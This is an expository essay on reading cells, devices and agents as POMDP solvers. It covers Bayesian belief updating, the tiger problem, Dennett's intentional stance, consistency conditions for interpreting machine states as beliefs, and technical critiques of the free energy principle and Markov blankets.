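# Reading physical and biological systems as POMDP solvers, and whether behaviour alone reveals a model of the world

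## Background: hidden states, beliefs and descriptions of a system

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the state of the world and must act on noisy evidence about it. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers coined the acronym before artificial intelligence researchers adopted the idea, according to a short history on R-universe, a repository of statistical software. Engineers use POMDPs to plan robot movements and machine maintenance. In a smaller literature, researchers start instead with an existing system, such as a cell, an animal or a trained network, and ask whether an observer can describe it as solving a POMDP, and so as having beliefs and a goal.

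A thermostat turns a boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A person who has lost her keys tries the hall table, then the kitchen, then goes back to the hall to check a coat pocket. Most people would say she believes the keys are probably in the coat. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold sounds absurd, yet it predicts the boiler's behaviour well. One difference is that the person has a memory, since her next move depends on where she has already looked, but memory is too weak a criterion for having beliefs. Explaining why requires some formal definitions.

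### The parts of a POMDP

A POMDP has five components:

- a set $H$ of hidden states, the ways the world might be;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- a set $S$ of sensor values;
- transition probabilities $\kappa(h', s \mid h, a)$, which give the chance that the world moves to state $h'$ and produces sensor value $s$ when it was in state $h$ and the agent took action $a$;
- a reward function $r(h, a)$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $h$.

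The agent's task is to maximise expected discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r(h_t, a_t)\right]$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and sensor values, including histories that never occur.

Since the agent never sees $h$, it can at best keep a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action $a$ and sensor value $s$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief state $b'$:

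$$b'(h') = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', s \mid h, a)\, b(h)}{\sum_{\bar h, \bar h'} \kappa(\bar h', s \mid \bar h, a)\, b(\bar h)}$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the world could have reached $h'$ while producing $s$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the keys lie either in the hall or in the kitchen and their owner has no idea which, so $b(\text{hall}) = 0.5$. A tag on the keyring beeps when she presses a button on her phone, and she places the sound in the correct room 80 percent of the time. She presses, and the beep seems to come from the hall. Her new belief is

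$$b'(\text{hall}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

A second beep from the hall raises this to $0.64/0.68$, or about 0.94. A beep from the kitchen then brings it back to exactly 0.8.

Suppose a flatmate moves the keys to the other room with probability 0.1 between beeps. The update now has two steps, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning under partial observability, calls prediction and correction. If the person looking for the keys has a belief of 0.8 that they are in the hall, she first allows for a possible move, which gives $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. She then corrects for the next beep, and if it comes from the hall, her belief rises to 0.92. The order of the beeps now matters. The sequence hall, hall, kitchen leaves her at 0.56 for the hall, while kitchen, hall, hall leaves her at 0.84, because earlier beeps count for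 less when the keys may have moved since.

### Choosing actions

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward of 10. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger placed at random.

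When only one decision is left, opening a door that has the tiger behind it with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $10 - 110q$. This is higher than the $-1$ for listening only when $q$ is below 0.10. At even odds, the expected reward for opening a door is $-45$.

With further decisions to come, the agent must also count what an action will teach it. The Bellman equation does so by defining the value of a belief state in terms of the belief states that may follow:

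$$V^*(b) = \max_{a \in A}\left[\sum_{h} b(h)\, r(h,a) + \gamma \sum_{s} \Pr(s \mid b, a)\, V^*(b_{a,s})\right]$$

Here $V^*(b)$ is the greatest expected discounted reward available from belief $b$, and $b_{a,s}$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and sensor value $s$. The first sum is the reward expected now, and the second is the value expected from later choices, which depends on the updated belief. At each belief, an optimal policy takes an action that attains the maximum. The equation has no separate term for gathering information. When listening is the best action, it is because it leads to more certain beliefs, which improve later choices.

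In the tiger problem, the solution is to listen until one side has produced two more sounds than the other, which makes the agent 97 percent sure where the tiger is. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of hearing from 85 to 65 percent, the required lead rose to five. A lead of four would make the agent 92 percent sure, enough to justify opening a door if only one decision remained, but when the task continues indefinitely, listening again is worth the penalty.

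Few POMDPs are this easy to solve. *Belief-State Engine* notes that exact solution is PSPACE-hard (roughly, at least as hard as any problem solvable with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time) over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one. Engineers therefore mostly use approximations. Describing a bacterium as solving a POMDP exactly is a strong claim unless the POMDP is very small.

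### Why the belief state is enough

The Bellman equation takes only $b$ as its argument, not the agent's whole history. This is enough because, once the current hidden state and the future actions are fixed, the past has no influence on future rewards and sensor values. The agent does not know the current hidden state, but $b$ gives the probability of each possible state given the entire history. So if two histories lead to the same $b$, any plan has the same prospects after either of them, and the same plans are best. The agent can compute the next belief from the old belief, the action and the sensor value, so it never needs to look up the history again.

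The latest sensor value alone is not enough, because it generally carries less information about the future than the history does. The belief summarises the history without loss, according to *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019). A designer can therefore split the controller into two parts. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes a filter that turns noisy sensor values into a belief state and a second part that turns the belief state into an action.

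That result shows what an optimal agent may discard, but it does not imply that an optimal system has to compute $b$. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a wider class of "sufficient information states", which includes the belief state. A sufficient information state is any summary that the agent can update step by step and that yields the same probabilities for the hidden state as the full history.

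The result also depends on the model being correct. Kaelbling and colleagues note that their agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief matches the true probabilities because the agent updates it with the true transition probabilities. A model that an observer attributes to a cell or an animal may differ from the true environment, and the system can then reason correctly from that model and still choose the wrong action.

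### Memory without beliefs

Asking whether a physical system fits this scheme requires a neutral description of the system, such as a Moore machine. A Moore machine has a set of internal states, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input, and a function that determines the output from the internal state alone. In the stochastic version, the rule gives probabilities for the next state. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use the stochastic Moore machine to describe physical systems because it covers the digital computers that control most artificial agents. A reactive mapping is much more limited, since its output depends only on its latest input.

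The simplest thermostat is a reactive mapping from temperature to switch position. Many real thermostats have a gap between their switching temperatures, so that the boiler comes on below 19 degrees, for example, and goes off above 21. At 20 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. This thermostat has one bit of memory, so it is not a reactive mapping, but a bent metal strip and a magnet are enough to explain its behaviour.

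The tiger problem is a more troubling case, because its optimal policy needs no probabilities at run time. A counter with five positions can carry it out. The counter moves one step in one direction for each sound on the left and one step in the other direction for each sound on the right. When it reaches either end, the agent opens a door and the counter returns to the middle. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a device a plan graph and extract it automatically from the solution of the Bellman equation.

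The counter performs far better than any deterministic reactive mapping. Even just after listening, opening a door based on one sound has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so the best deterministic reactive mapping listens forever, with a reward of −1 per step. The counter averages a reward of about 4 per door opened, after subtracting 1 for each of roughly 2.7 listens. It is optimal and has memory, and it could be built from a ratchet and two levers. Each position also corresponds to a definite belief (85 percent confidence one step from the middle, 97 percent at two steps), so an observer can consistently interpret the counter as having beliefs. Biehl and Virgo give formal conditions for such an interpretation.

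### Two ways of describing the same system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard vocabulary for this choice, which he explains in *True Believers* (1981). Someone who takes the physical stance towards a system predicts its behaviour from its physical constitution and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Between these is the design stance, in which one predicts that a system will behave as designed, for example that an alarm clock will ring when its maker meant it to. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. A lectern does not qualify, because we already know it will stay where it is, and crediting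 it with a desire to stay there adds no predictive power.

In principle, the physical stance can be applied to any system. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) starts from the observation that the laws of physics are the same in a region of space that contains a human as in one that does not. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict Wall Street particle by particle, but argues that they would still miss something real, namely that countless different finger movements and sounds all amount to ordering the same 500 shares and have the same effect on the market. McCarthy (1979) had defended a similar position for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, arguing that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what people know about its state.

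Researchers have long disagreed about whether thermostats have beliefs. Dennett, half in jest, grants a thermostat about half a dozen, and he sees no sharp line between it and a person. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter standard, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single physiological mechanism covers just those cases, so saying that the animal wants food unifies cases that a physiological description would leave separate. In a thermostat, one mechanism covers every case, so attributing beliefs to it unifies nothing. The tiger counter also fails this standard, even though it is optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) leaves open which systems are truly agents and studies what it takes for a system to behave as if it were one.

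### Five kinds of evidence

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different evidence in mind. The tiger counter makes the differences easy to see, especially when compared with a program that stores a probability, updates it by Bayes' rule, and looks up the best action.

At minimum, an observer has one trajectory, a single run of inputs and outputs. Suppose two sounds come from the left and the system then opens the right-hand door. This trajectory fits the counter, but it also fits a device that opens a door after any two matching sounds in a row, and one that always opens the right-hand door on its third move.

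The full policy settles such questions. After the sounds left, right, right, the counter listens again, while the matching-sounds device opens a door. McGregor and colleagues assume their imaginary theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials, which is more than any experimenter knows. But the full policy cannot distinguish the counter from the Bayesian program, because both give the same output after every history.

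An observer can learn more by giving the system different goals and recording its policy for each. A person who knows her flat, for example, can fetch an umbrella instead of her keys. If the penalty for meeting the tiger falls from 100 to 10, opening a door after one sound gives an average reward of 7, and a system that recomputed its policy would stop waiting for a second sound. The counter has no input for the penalty, so it behaves as before.

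Changing the environment while keeping the goal the same is a separate test. Dennett points out that one could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train and it would regulate level or speed just as well, whereas a system with richer senses would detect the difference and change its state. If hearing accuracy in the tiger problem drops from 85 to 65 percent, a lead of two gives only 78 percent confidence, and the counter loses nearly 15 points on average for each door it opens. A Bayesian program that still assumed 85 percent accuracy would lose exactly as much, so failure after a change could reflect either an outdated model or no model.

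Finally, an observer can look inside the system and follow its internal dynamics, meaning how its states change with each input. The counter and the program differ at this level, since the counter holds a position and the program holds a probability and a table of the world's behaviour. Biehl and Virgo rely on this kind of evidence and concede that full knowledge of the physical level is a strong assumption. Dennett separates it from behavioural evidence for another reason. He thinks it is beyond serious doubt that people's actions show a pattern of belief and desire, but he treats the claim that a matching pattern of inner states produces it as a further empirical hypothesis, and he finds the reasons for that hypothesis good but not overwhelming.

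### Three senses of having a model

A world model is information that can be used to predict how actions affect the environment. Whether a system "has" one depends on where that information is supposed to be.

A system's model of the world may be only something an observer attributes to it. In Biehl and Virgo's scheme, the hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and need no physical counterpart. The counter has a model in this sense as soon as someone describes its positions as degrees of belief about a tiger, even if no tiger has ever existed.

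The information may instead be extractable from the policy, meaning that an analyst who knows what the system would do can use this to calculate facts about the environment. For example, an analyst who knows the payoffs and assumes that the counter's policy is optimal can infer from the lead of two that hearing is more than 65 percent reliable, but not that it is 85 percent reliable. The analyst does this calculation, and the counter need not perform any part of it.

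The system may instead use the model internally. Some internal state then carries the information, and changing that state changes the behaviour to suit the new information. If an engineer changes the stored 85 percent in the Bayesian program to 65 and the program recomputes its table of actions, it will wait for a lead of five. The counter has no such number to change. Kaelbling and colleagues used a complete model of the tiger problem to calculate the plan graph, but the finished device runs without the model.

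## When internal states can be read as beliefs

An observer who can follow a system's internal dynamics still needs a criterion for deciding when its states count as beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposes one for systems that only receive inputs and change state. The criterion compares how the system's state changes with how a belief should change under Bayes' rule. Biehl and Virgo added actions and rewards a year later.

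### Machines, maps and models

In this scheme, a machine has a set $Y$ of internal states, a set $S$ of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. In a noisy machine, the rule gives probabilities for the next state. This is a Moore machine without the outputs.

The observer adds an interpretation map $\psi$ and an attributed model $\kappa$. The map assigns to each internal state $y$ a probability distribution $\psi(h \mid y)$ over some set of hidden states. The model $\kappa(h', s \mid h)$ gives the probability that a world in hidden state $h$ moves to hidden state $h'$ and produces input $s$. The model has the same form as the transition probabilities of a POMDP, but without the action.

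So far, the observer can assign any belief to any state, such as the belief that it is Tuesday to one position of a thermostat's metal strip. Her choices are restricted once we consider how beliefs change when an input arrives. She can find the new belief in two ways. She can follow the machine into its next state and look up the belief she assigned to that state, or she can update the old belief by Bayes' rule, using the attributed model. The interpretation is consistent if both ways always lead to the same belief.

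For a finite deterministic machine, write $f(y,s)$ for the next state. The consistency equation is then

$$\psi(h' \mid f(y,s)) = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', s \mid h)\,\psi(h \mid y)}{\sum_{\bar h, \bar h'} \kappa(\bar h', s \mid \bar h)\,\psi(\bar h \mid y)}$$

for every $y$, $s$ and $h'$, as long as the denominator is not zero. The left-hand side is the belief that goes with the state the machine ends up in, and the right-hand side is the ordinary Bayesian update. The machine does not have to calculate the right-hand side. It only has to end up in a state with the correct label.

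Virgo and colleagues prove that if a deterministic machine's interpreted beliefs agree with Bayes' rule at each step, they also agree over whole sequences. After any series of inputs that the model allows, the belief at the final state is the one that Bayes' rule gives for the entire series. An experimenter could in principle test whether a particular interpretation is consistent by measuring how the machine changes state.

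### The difference counter

One of their examples is a machine that receives the results of coin tosses and stores only $d$, the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can read it as deciding between two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability $p$ or with probability $1-p$, where $p > 1/2$.

Suppose the observer assigns even odds at $d = 0$. Heads is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely from a coin biased towards heads as from one biased towards tails, so each head multiplies the odds by that factor. Each tail divides them by it. A head and a tail therefore cancel, and the odds depend only on the difference:

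$$\frac{\psi(\text{biased to heads} \mid d)}{\psi(\text{biased to tails} \mid d)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}$$

The observer still has to choose $p$. The table gives the probability that the coin favours heads for two choices.

| $d$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.999 |

Both columns satisfy the consistency equation. If the counter stands at 1, another head should raise the belief to $0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845$ when $p$ is 0.7, and to $0.81/0.82 = 0.988$ when $p$ is 0.9. These are the two columns' entries for $d = 2$. The counter moves from 1 to 2 in both cases, so its move doesn't favour either column. Virgo and colleagues set $p$ to 0.75, which gives 0.9 at $d = 2$. The starting odds are also a free choice, since an observer could assign odds of three to one at $d = 0$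 and multiply all the other odds by three. The tiger counter is the same device with a door-opening lever at each end, and its confidence levels of 85 and 97 percent come from setting $p$ to 0.85.

Some ways of reading the counter's states as beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose the observer's two hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time or 20 percent of the time. A head then multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 3.5 and a tail multiplies them by 0.375, so a head followed by a tail should raise the belief in it from 0.5 to about 0.57. But the counter returns to its starting state, so the same state would have to represent both beliefs.

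The counter also cannot be read as estimating the coin's bias from the whole range between 0 and 1. Two heads in two tosses and twelve heads in twenty-two tosses both leave it at $d = 2$, but someone who began by treating every bias as equally likely would expect a bias of 0.75 in the first case and about 0.54 in the second. Virgo and colleagues describe another machine, which stores the totals of heads and tails separately and can be read this way. It also supports the two-hypothesis readings, because the two totals determine $d$.

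So the dynamics rule out many readings but still leave more than one. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that something outside the machine could single out one reading, such as a designer's intentions or the effect for which evolution selected the device.

### False beliefs and impossible inputs

The consistency equation does not include the true environment. Suppose someone disconnects the counter from the coin and connects it to a switch that alternates between heads and tails. The count goes 1, 0, 1, 0, and on the reading with $p = 0.7$, the machine's belief alternates between 0.7 and 0.5 forever. A person would soon notice the pattern, but the attributed model treats the tosses as independent, so on this reading the machine cannot detect it and its beliefs remain consistent. Virgo and colleagues designed the scheme this way because a reasoner can be consistent and wrong,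 and because a system that reasons correctly in one environment may later end up in another.

Bayes' rule gives no answer when an input has probability zero under the attributed model. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails. A three-state machine could start in a blank state and move to a "two heads" state on the first head or a "two tails" state on the first tail. If a tail arrives while the machine is in the "two heads" state, the denominator of the consistency equation is zero. Virgo and colleagues call such an input subjectively impossible. It may well happen in reality, but the observer has attributed to the machine certainty that it will not. They let the machine respond in any way, even by moving at random, and compare this to the rule in logic that any statement follows from a contradiction.

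This exemption is generous because it allows even a faulty counter to be read, consistently and non-trivially, as a clock. Suppose the counter adds one for each head but jumps to a random number on each tail. An observer can read each head as a tick and $d$ as the number of ticks so far, with the machine certain both of the time and that tails never occurs. If half the tosses are tails, half of the machine's inputs are impossible on this reading, yet the equation still holds. Virgo and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as leaving some states without any belief or adding conditions on what may follow an impossible input, but they do not develop them.

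### Why noise matters

In other respects the equation is very strict. A noisy machine can go from the same state, with the same input, to several different next states. Each next state that has any chance of occurring must then carry the correct updated belief. In the finite case the condition is

$$\gamma(y' \mid y, s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(h', s \mid y) = \psi(s \mid y)\,\psi(h' \mid y')$$

where $\gamma(y' \mid y, s)$ is the probability that the machine moves from $y$ to $y'$ on input $s$, and $\psi(h', s \mid y)$ is the probability, on the observer's reading, that hidden state $h'$ and input $s$ come next. Only the possibility of the transition matters, so a chance of one in a billion counts as much as a chance of one half.

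A finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. If every transition were possible, the machine could move to any of its states after receiving an input $s$ that the attributed model allows in its current state $y$. Bayes' rule gives a single updated belief for that $y$ and $s$, so every state would have to carry that same belief. The belief would then never change, and the interpretation would be trivial.

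A similar argument applies to the difference counter, even though it is infinite. Suppose it misses one head in a million and stays where it is. After a head at $d$, the counter may be at $d$ or at $d+1$, so both positions must carry the same updated belief. This holds for every $d$, so even this rare error forces all positions to carry the same belief. That severely limits the scheme's use for cells, where thermal noise may leave hardly any transition with a probability of exactly zero. An equation for approximate updating would be the natural remedy, and Virgo and colleagues expect that one exists. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the scheme in a different direction, to beliefs that consist of a set of possibilities without probabilities.

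### Deriving beliefs from the true environment

The best-known rival approach derives the model from the true joint behaviour of the system and its surroundings, rather than leaving the choice to the observer. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed this approach since the mid-2000s as the free energy principle, and *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) is a standard statement of it. They argue that if a system has a suitable boundary with its environment and the two together settle into a steady state, the system's internal states will look as if they were inferring what lies outside.

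Free energy here is a statistical quantity. Let $\eta$ stand for the external states, $s$ for the sensory states through which they affect the system, and $a$ for the active states through which the system affects them. If $q(\eta)$ is a belief about the external states, its free energy is

$$F = -\ln p(s,a) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s,a)\big)$$

The first term is large when the current sensory and active states are improbable. The second term measures how far the belief is from the correct posterior $p(\eta \mid s,a)$ and is zero only when the two are equal. When $s$ and $a$ are fixed, reducing $F$ moves the belief towards the posterior, so a system whose internal states reduced $F$ would be doing approximate Bayesian inference.

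*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) and *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) reconstruct the argument and test its steps on linear systems with random noise. The argument's premises have changed between versions. The original version assumes that the external states and the internal states $\mu$ can influence each other only through an interface, made up of the sensory and active states. For a cell, the membrane could be this interface. Virgo and colleagues point out that a version from 2021 drops this assumption. It lets any variable influence any other directly and keeps only a statistical condition, the Markov blanket described below.

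The whole system, including the environment, must also settle into a steady state, meaning a fixed probability distribution $p(\eta, s, a, \mu)$. The posterior in the formula for $F$ comes from this distribution, so the model is derived from the system's true statistics. The difference counter has no steady state, because $d$ drifts without limit if the coin is biased, and its spread keeps growing even if the coin is fair. The free energy argument therefore does not apply to the counter, although it can be an exact Bayesian reasoner under the consistency equation.

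Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) report in *The Problem of Meaning* that some critics doubt organisms have steady states, because living things go through changes such as embryonic development and metamorphosis. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that a system can revisit certain states on average without ever settling into them, but they concede that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models.

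### The Markov blanket

The best-known premise is that, given the sensory and active states, the internal and external states are statistically independent:

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid s, a) = p(\eta \mid s, a)\,p(\mu \mid s, a)$$

A set of variables that separates two others in this way is a Markov blanket. Biehl and colleagues prove that an interface does not guarantee a Markov blanket, nor a Markov blanket an interface. In one of their counterexamples, four variables form a proper interface with no direct link between inside and outside. Their figures imply that a correlation of about 0.15 remains between the internal and external variables even when the sensory and active variables are fixed. In another counterexample, the blanket condition holds even though inside and outside are directly linked.

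An interface can fail to be a blanket because the internal and external states both depend on past sensory and active states, which the present ones do not fully determine. The two sides can therefore remain dependent on each other even when the present sensory and active states are fixed. In weakly coupled linear systems, Aguilera and colleagues find that this dependence vanishes to a first approximation but generally reappears in the next when the same sensory or active state acts on both sides. It disappears only for special arrangements or for parameter values whose effects happen to cancel.

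*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested the condition in a nonlinear simulation. The Gray-Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse, and at certain settings produces spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson measured the average concentration of one chemical inside each spot and in a ring just outside it, and used the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's boundary as the blanket. Controlling for this flow removed only 38 to 40 percent of the variance that inside and outside shared, and it raised their mutual information, a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence, by 73 percent. Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so among spots with the same flow, a higher concentration on one side goes with a higher concentration on the other. Controlling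 for the concentration at the boundary instead lowered the dependence by 19 percent.

Pearson knows of no earlier direct test of this kind. The result comes from a single-author preprint and covers only two averages, not every way of dividing up the full system, so another kind of blanket could still exist. A band of the surrounding field about one spot radius thick did separate the spot from everything beyond it. But, as Pearson notes, any field with short-range interactions would show this, so it is not evidence of inference.

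### From the blanket to inference

Even with a blanket, the argument needs a further restriction on how the system moves. In a steady state, the average motion has two parts. One moves towards more probable states and counteracts the spread caused by noise. The other, the solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states. To link the motion of the external states to free energy, Friston and colleagues assume that the solenoidal flow does not couple the external, sensory, active and internal states to one another.

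Aguilera and colleagues find that in weakly coupled systems with uniform noise, this requires the influences between groups to be symmetric, so if sensory states act on internal states, internal states must act on them equally strongly. But versions that keep the interface don't allow internal states to act directly on sensory states, so sensory states cannot act directly on internal states either. Biehl and colleagues reach the same result in a different way. The groups then form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal, and there seems to be little reason to still call the sensory states sensory. This is probably the most damaging technical objection for a theory of perception.

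Each state of the blanket has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and the argument next assumes that a smooth function $\sigma$ maps the first to the second. In a house with a stove that gives off constant heat, for example, the most likely temperatures might be 16 degrees inside and 4 outside when the wall is at 10, and 18 inside and 6 outside when the wall is at 12. Then $\sigma$ maps 18 degrees inside to 6 degrees outside, and on the free energy reading, air at 18 degrees encodes a belief that it is about 6 degrees outside. Aguilera and colleagues show that such maps exist in a wide class of linear systems, with or without a Markov blanket, so the premise is easy to satisfy and gives little support for saying that a system makes inferences.

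Another question is which internal quantity carries the belief. In Friston's original argument, it was the internal state $\mu$ itself. Each value of $\mu$ fixed a distribution $q(\eta \mid \mu)$, and Friston argued that the dynamics made this distribution equal to the posterior. Biehl and colleagues construct systems with a Markov blanket for which no suitable $q$ exists, and others for which it exists but lies arbitrarily far from the posterior. Friston had inferred that the distance between $q$ and the posterior is zero from the premise that it does not vary with the internal and active states, but a constant distance can have any size.

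Newer versions replace the actual internal state with the most likely internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues accept that this is a different proposal, to which their counterexamples do not apply. But the most likely internal state depends only on $s$ and $a$, so it cannot contain any information about the outside that the blanket lacks, and it is unclear why the belief should belong to the interior rather than the boundary. Biehl and colleagues add that none of this affects models in which a researcher simply assumes an agent that minimises free energy.

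The last step goes from average tendencies to behaviour. The earlier premises imply that, averaged over every occasion on which the blanket is in a given state, the external states change in the direction that lowers free energy. But the conclusion is about how the most likely external state moves as the blanket changes over time, which Aguilera and colleagues object is a different quantity. In the house, the wall might pass through 12 degrees every evening as the air outside cools and every morning as it warms. The outdoor temperature's average rate of change when the wall is at 12 degrees is then zero, although the temperature was changing on each occasion.

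Their calculations support this. With weak coupling and no circulation between the groups, the average flow of the external states is zero to a first approximation, while the most likely external state keeps moving. The two agree only in a noiseless system whose agent observes the environment but never affects it. Friston and colleagues have since restated the claim so that it covers only averages. Aguilera and colleagues compare the restated claim to saying that a population maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what an individual animal will do.

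Defenders of the principle have conceded part of this criticism. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the derivations largely correct and accepts that the version based on states is wrong for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledge that earlier papers described the motion of the most likely state ambiguously, but argue that the critics misinterpret the relation between surprise and free energy. The conjecture about paths is a reason to keep working on the principle, but until someone proves it, the argument from states to beliefs has a gap.

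### Blankets in the world and blankets in models

A philosophical objection would remain even if the mathematics were sound. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) argues that the term "Markov blanket" covers two different things. Markov blankets began as a tool in Bayesian statistics, where researchers use them to simplify inference within a model. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and contrast them with the seemingly realist use in the free energy literature, where a blanket marks the actual boundary between an agent and its environment (summarised in Baltieri, 2021). Finding a blanket in a model of a cell does not by itself show that the cell has such a boundary, let alone that it infers anything across it.

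The published responses differ widely. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two uses. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge it from a realist position. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that the blanket depends on the observer, and *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if one accepts Friston's kind of blanket, it does not justify the conclusions his supporters want to draw from it.

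A related worry is that the free energy principle is too general, which *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still lists as the core criticism of it. Kiverstein and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the principle, grant that one can model swinging pendulums as inferring each other's hidden states, and that in such cases inference is only a description. They reserve a stronger notion, adaptive active inference, for systems that select actions by their expected consequences and so change their own relation to the environment. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on what a system does and can't be drawn from its Markov blanket.

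Virgo and colleagues find both parts of their own scheme, an interpretation map and a model, in the free energy literature. The map takes an internal state $\mu$ to a bell curve centred on $\sigma(\mu)$, and the attributed model is derived from the steady state. The tiger counter has a steady state because it returns to the middle after opening a door, so it can be used to compare the two approaches. If its hearing is only 65 percent reliable, the true statistics give 78 percent confidence at a lead of two, and a belief derived from them must match. Under the consistency equation, an observer can also say that the counter is 97 percent confident and mistaken, which would explain why it opens the door so soon. Deriving the model from the environment leaves the observer no choice of model, but it also rules out correct reasoning from a false one. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a consistency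 equation for approximate inference might let the free energy principle keep the model separate from the environment and do without the steady state, but they leave the equation to future work.

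## When a system can be read as solving a POMDP

The consistency equation covers a system's inputs and state changes but not its outputs, such as a thermostat switching a boiler or the tiger counter opening doors. To credit such a system with goals, an observer has to connect the system's beliefs to its actions. Biehl and Virgo's definition, presented at a 2022 workshop on active inference, makes this connection. Roughly, an observer can read a system as solving a POMDP if the system's beliefs change by Bayes' rule and each of its outputs is the optimal action for its current belief.

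### The definition

The system is a Moore machine with internal states $Y$, inputs $S$, outputs $A$ and a function $\omega$ that gives the output $\omega(y)$ in each state $y$. The observer chooses a POMDP whose sensor values are the machine's inputs and whose actions are its outputs. She is free to choose the POMDP's hidden states, transition probabilities $\kappa$, reward function $r$ and discount factor. She also chooses an interpretation map $\psi$.

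Her choices have to satisfy two conditions. For a deterministic machine that moves from state $y$ to state $f(y,s)$ on input $s$, the first is

$$\psi(h' \mid f(y,s)) = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', s \mid h, \omega(y))\,\psi(h \mid y)}{\sum_{\bar h, \bar h'} \kappa(\bar h', s \mid \bar h, \omega(y))\,\psi(\bar h \mid y)}$$

whenever the denominator is not zero. This is the consistency equation with the machine's own output added to the model. The second condition is

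$$\omega(y) = \pi^*\big(\psi(\cdot \mid y)\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy of the attributed POMDP, which gives an action for every belief.

The tiger counter shows why the first condition has to include the output. On the usual reading, a lead of two represents 97 percent confidence about where the tiger is. One step later the counter is back in the middle, which represents even odds, whatever sound it received. A single sound could not justify such a large change, but the change is correct because the counter has just opened a door, which in the attributed model makes the tiger's position random again.

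The second condition rules out readings that the first allows. The counter's movements alone are compatible with hearing that is either 85 or 65 percent reliable. But with the rewards of the original tiger problem, an agent with 65 percent hearing should wait for a lead of five, so the observer can no longer attribute both that hearing and those rewards to the counter. The second condition rules out nothing further if the reward is the same for every action in every hidden state, since every action is then optimal.

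Suppose the machine is in state $y$ and receives an input that the attributed model allows. Biehl and Virgo prove from the definition's two conditions that every state it might enter next carries the belief given by the POMDP's own update rule, starting from $\psi(\cdot \mid y)$ and taking the optimal action. The second condition requires the machine's output $\omega(y)$ to be the optimal action $\pi^*(\psi(\cdot \mid y))$. Replacing $\omega(y)$ with this action in the first condition gives the update rule.

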